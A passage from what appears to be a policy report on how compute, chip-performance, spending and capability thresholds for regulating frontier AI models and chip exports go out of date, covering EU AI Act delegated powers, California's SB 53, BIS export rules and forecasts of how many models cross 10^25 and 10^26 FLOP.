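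Erben and colleagues mention the option of lowering the threshold only for models developed after a certain date. This would leave older models unaffected but make the law more complicated. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other legal powers to cover small, capable models. They also argue that the threshold should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than track a fixed level of capability. This makes the threshold easier to administer, but models that were once worth examining drop out when better ones appear, whether or not the older models have become safer.

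### A forecast of how many models the thresholds will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each threshold through 2028. They start with all the compute available for AI and divide it up:

- They assume that the total grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, from a forecast of chip supply and use, and 6.3, the growth in training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models from 2017 to 2023. The lower figure gets three times the weight.
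- They assign 40 percent of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, to training models that developers release. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.
- They draw the largest model's share of that training compute at random, mostly between 5 and 50 percent.
- They spread the training compute over models of different sizes in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

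A program then fills each size class with randomly chosen models until it has used up the compute, and counts the models above each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times. The table gives the median results.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of the year | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
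| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 31 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The uncertainty is large. For the end of 2028, the 90 percent intervals run from 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and from 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. For the last row, they run from 6 to 35 models a year between 2025 and 2028.

The table makes the fixed thresholds look worse than they are, because its first two rows count every model ever released and the last row counts only one year's. Going by the medians, about 48 new models would cross 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028, and 34 would cross 10²⁶. A regulator would have about three times as many new models to examine under the European threshold as under the relative one, rather than the eleven times implied by the table. It would also have to monitor the older models for as long as people used them.

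The steady count of 14 to 16 also follows largely from the method. If developers divide their compute among large and small models in the same way every year, the number of models close to the largest stays the same however fast the total grows. The actual number within a factor of ten of the largest has varied more, at 7, 19, 16 and 11 in the years from 2020 to 2023. All four are within the program's 90 percent intervals for those years, as are the counts for the fixed thresholds. But Kumar and Manning had fitted the program to data from the same period, so this is a weak test.

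The database also leaves out models that weren't notable, so the medians are more likely to be too low. Some models in the forecast would not fall under European law because they never reach the EU market, and it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose models.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 34 given by a straight line between the forecasts for the ends of 2024 and 2025. Two of the 33 had estimates above 10²⁶. However, the count is uncertain. When developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimated a model's compute from its test scores. On models whose compute it knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that it thought were below 10²⁵ FLOP, though it couldn't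 rule out that they were above it.

That list ends in mid-2025, so the forecast of 77 and 24 models for the end of 2026 can only be checked indirectly. One of its assumptions was that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth rate will approach it, so the assumption was close and perhaps a little low.

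Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projects how much developers will invest in the largest run, then draws the other models from the historical distribution. Its median projection is about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By 2030 it projects 235, with a range of 61 to 528. It counts a model and its later reasoning version as one, so a law that counted them separately would cover more models.

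Erben and colleagues made their own projection of how many models a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would cover, and their estimates for three dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. In all three forecasts, a fixed threshold covers more models every year, but a regulator can't use them to decide how many people to hire.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A relative threshold is defined by its distance from the current frontier. Kumar and Manning describe how one might work for models. At the start of each quarter, the regulator looks up the largest training run so far. A model trained during that quarter is covered if its training compute is at least a tenth of that run's.

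Developers would know the threshold at the start of each quarter, but it could change a lot from one quarter to the next. Before Grok-3, the largest training run in Epoch AI's list was Gemini Ultra, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10²⁵, more than nine times as high. Of the 25 models in the list with a numerical estimate, 19 are below the higher threshold. A new model of GPT-4o's size would have been well above the threshold in January 2025 and below it a few months later, because another company had trained a larger model.

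Erben and colleagues worry that leading companies would choose what to disclose in order to influence the threshold. A company with one enormous model could announce its compute early, raising the threshold and exempting its own smaller models. They suggest following the growth trend of many leading models instead of the single largest run. If the European threshold had risen four- to fivefold a year from December 2023, in line with that trend, it would have been between 4 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024. That is higher than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ used for GPT-4o, the largest 2024 model in Epoch's database. The compute used for the largest models did not grow that year and then jumped, so a threshold rising at a steady rate would have matched neither the pause nor the jump.

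Relative thresholds have another weakness when applied to chips. The table illustrates it with a hypothetical rule under which BIS, since 2024, would have required a license only for chips with at least a third of the TPP of the best chip on sale. The TPP figures for the B200 and B300 are approximate and come from the National Law Review.

| Best chip | TPP | Line at one third | Chips that fall below it |
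|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 36,000 | 12,000 | A100 |
| B300 (August 2025) | 54,000 | 18,000 | also the H100 and H200 |
| Rubin (August 2026) | 140,000 | 46,700 | also the MI325X and B200 |

The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, could have been exported freely to China from August 2025, four months before President Trump announced that he would permit its sale. This would have required no official decision, and none of the conditions that BIS later attached would have applied. A year later, Rubin would have made the B200 exportable too, though the government still refuses to let NVIDIA sell that chip in China.

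The choice of measure matters as much as the fraction. The B300 has a higher TPP than the B200 only because its 4-bit arithmetic is faster. If the threshold had been a third of the best 16-bit speed, the H200 would have remained controlled until Rubin, and the B200 would still be controlled now. BIS would also have to define which chip counts as the best. Cerebras makes processors much larger than anything NVIDIA sells, and counting one of them could raise the threshold for everyone.

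A smaller fraction doesn't solve the problem. To keep the H200 under control after Rubin, the threshold would have to be about 11 percent of the best chip's TPP. When the B200 was the best chip, that fraction would have put the threshold just under 4,100, which is stricter than the current 4,800.

For these reasons, an automatic threshold works better for reporting duties, where mistakes are easier to correct, than for export controls. BIS could still use a formula to decide when to review the export control threshold and let officials decide whether to change it.

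No threshold now in force for AI models or single chips adjusts automatically. The closest thing to an automatic adjustment in American chip policy is the volume cap for China, which is set at half of a product's American shipments. The cap has hardly moved, because American customers have mostly stopped buying the products it covers.

### Reviews and delegated powers

Most legislatures that worry about thresholds becoming outdated have relied on officials to update them. The AI Act gives the Commission this power through delegated acts, which let it change specified parts of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object. Article 51 gives two reasons for a change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency." Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware can be a reason to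 raise it, since cheaper compute brings more developers above it.

The Commission had not used the power by July 27, 2026, the date of the latest official text, which still gives 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulatory news service MLex reported, apparently in 2025, that the Commission would meet with member states on September 18 to present a plan for updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Epoch AI's rough estimate for Mistral Large 2, a French model, is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption of risk.

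In February 2026, the review was on the Commission's list of priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. That July, the EU amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems but didn't change the threshold. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments didn't suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models.

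The Commission's hesitation is understandable, because if it had adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have had to start on the next revision almost as soon as it finished the first. Erben and colleagues recommended that threshold in 2025, when Epoch AI had numerical estimates above it for only two models. By Kumar and Manning's medians, the number of models above it would pass through their preferred range of 10 to 20 during 2026 and reach 47 by the end of 2027.

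Erben and colleagues therefore recommend two reviews a year, with the option of an extra one after a breakthrough. Each review should look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient algorithms have become. Because the new threshold has to last until the next review and compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, it should allow for a doubling in six months. They warn that companies may time their training runs or announcements around fixed dates. The preferred option in a later chapter of their report is continuous assessment by a dedicated body, which could react faster but would need more staff and give developers less certainty.

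California chose a slower cycle in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, including the one with the 10²⁶ threshold. Any change would require the legislature to pass an amendment. If the trend holds, the compute used in the largest training run will grow four- to fivefold between annual reports.

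President Biden's 2023 executive order went further than California by requiring regular updates. But BIS took eleven months to propose its first definition, and President Trump revoked the order before the proposal took effect. So far, neither the European power nor the American review duties have changed a threshold in force. BIS has repeatedly changed its chip rules under its general powers, without a schedule and often in response to new NVIDIA designs.

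### Combined technical criteria

Lawmakers can also add a second criterion, so that less depends on any one number. The effect depends on whether a rule covers products that meet either condition or only those that meet both. BIS's 2022 chip test required both, so NVIDIA avoided it with chips that met only one. Since 2023, a chip can need a license because of either its TPP or its density, which is harder to get around.

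California's vetoed SB 1047 originally used only a compute threshold. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the final version added a minimum training cost of $100 million for a new model and $10 million for a fine-tuned one.

The cost condition would have partly updated the threshold automatically. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁶, which would have been the real threshold. If the price of compute halved, the threshold would rise to 2.9 × 10²⁶ without an amendment. But it would not rise with developers' spending, and Epoch AI estimates that investment in the largest training run grows about threefold a year. The threshold would therefore still have fallen behind the frontier, though more slowly than a fixed one. A company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model would also have been exempt. Because of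 the veto, nobody knows how the condition would have worked in practice.

### Thresholds for companies

A law can also apply to companies above a certain size and cover everything they develop. This has advantages over counting the operations used to train each model. A company can't escape the law by distilling its large model into a small one, and officials don't have to decide where one training run ends and another begins. The law can cover models that the company uses only internally. It also exempts small companies, which addresses the main complaint about low compute thresholds.

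California already uses a revenue test for the additional duties in SB 53, which begin at $500 million in annual revenue. But the test only narrows the group of companies that meet the compute threshold, so it doesn't bring in a large company whose models all stay below that threshold.

Thresholds based on spending also become outdated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A threshold of $500 million a year would have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it was already one of the leading developers. Anthropic now spends that much in less than five days. If other companies' spending also rises, even if it stays well below Anthropic's, the same threshold will soon cover many companies that are nowhere near the frontier.

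Company size is also a poor guide to a model's danger when the training method is cheap. DeepSeek trained V3 on relatively few chips, and a start-up that builds on someone else's model may have almost no revenue. A test based on company size works best for duties that depend on a company's resources, such as running a security program or hiring outside evaluators. It works less well for finding the next surprising model.

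### Capability tests

The most direct approach is to test what a model can do. The Commission can already use such tests when it classifies a model below the compute threshold, and its scientific panel can alert it to candidates. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a developer that contests the presumption of risk for a model above the threshold has to base its case on the model's capabilities. On paper, the EU can therefore correct for covering too many or too few models without changing the threshold.

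The two corrections differ in practice because a developer has a strong incentive to present evidence that its model is harmless, while the Commission has to find a small, capable model on its own and build a case. Designating such models would help most when the compute threshold catches too few models, but the Commission's February list of priorities also postponed work on the criteria for designation. LexisNexis notes that it was uncertain whether this meant a delay beyond 2026.

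Some capability tests also become outdated as models improve. A pass mark of 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, would have separated OpenAI's o1 from GPT-4o. As more models pass, a regulator who wants to identify the most advanced ones has to raise the mark. But a test for a specific danger, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, can keep the same passing standard for as long as the danger stays the same. Evaluators only need to replace test questions when they leak into training data.

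But a test can't entirely replace the compute threshold, because evaluators can run it only on a finished model. A regulator can still use a somewhat outdated threshold to decide which developers to call first. An outdated threshold becomes a serious problem when the law gives the regulator no other way to cover a model, as in California, or when crossing the threshold leads directly to a ban, as it can for chips.
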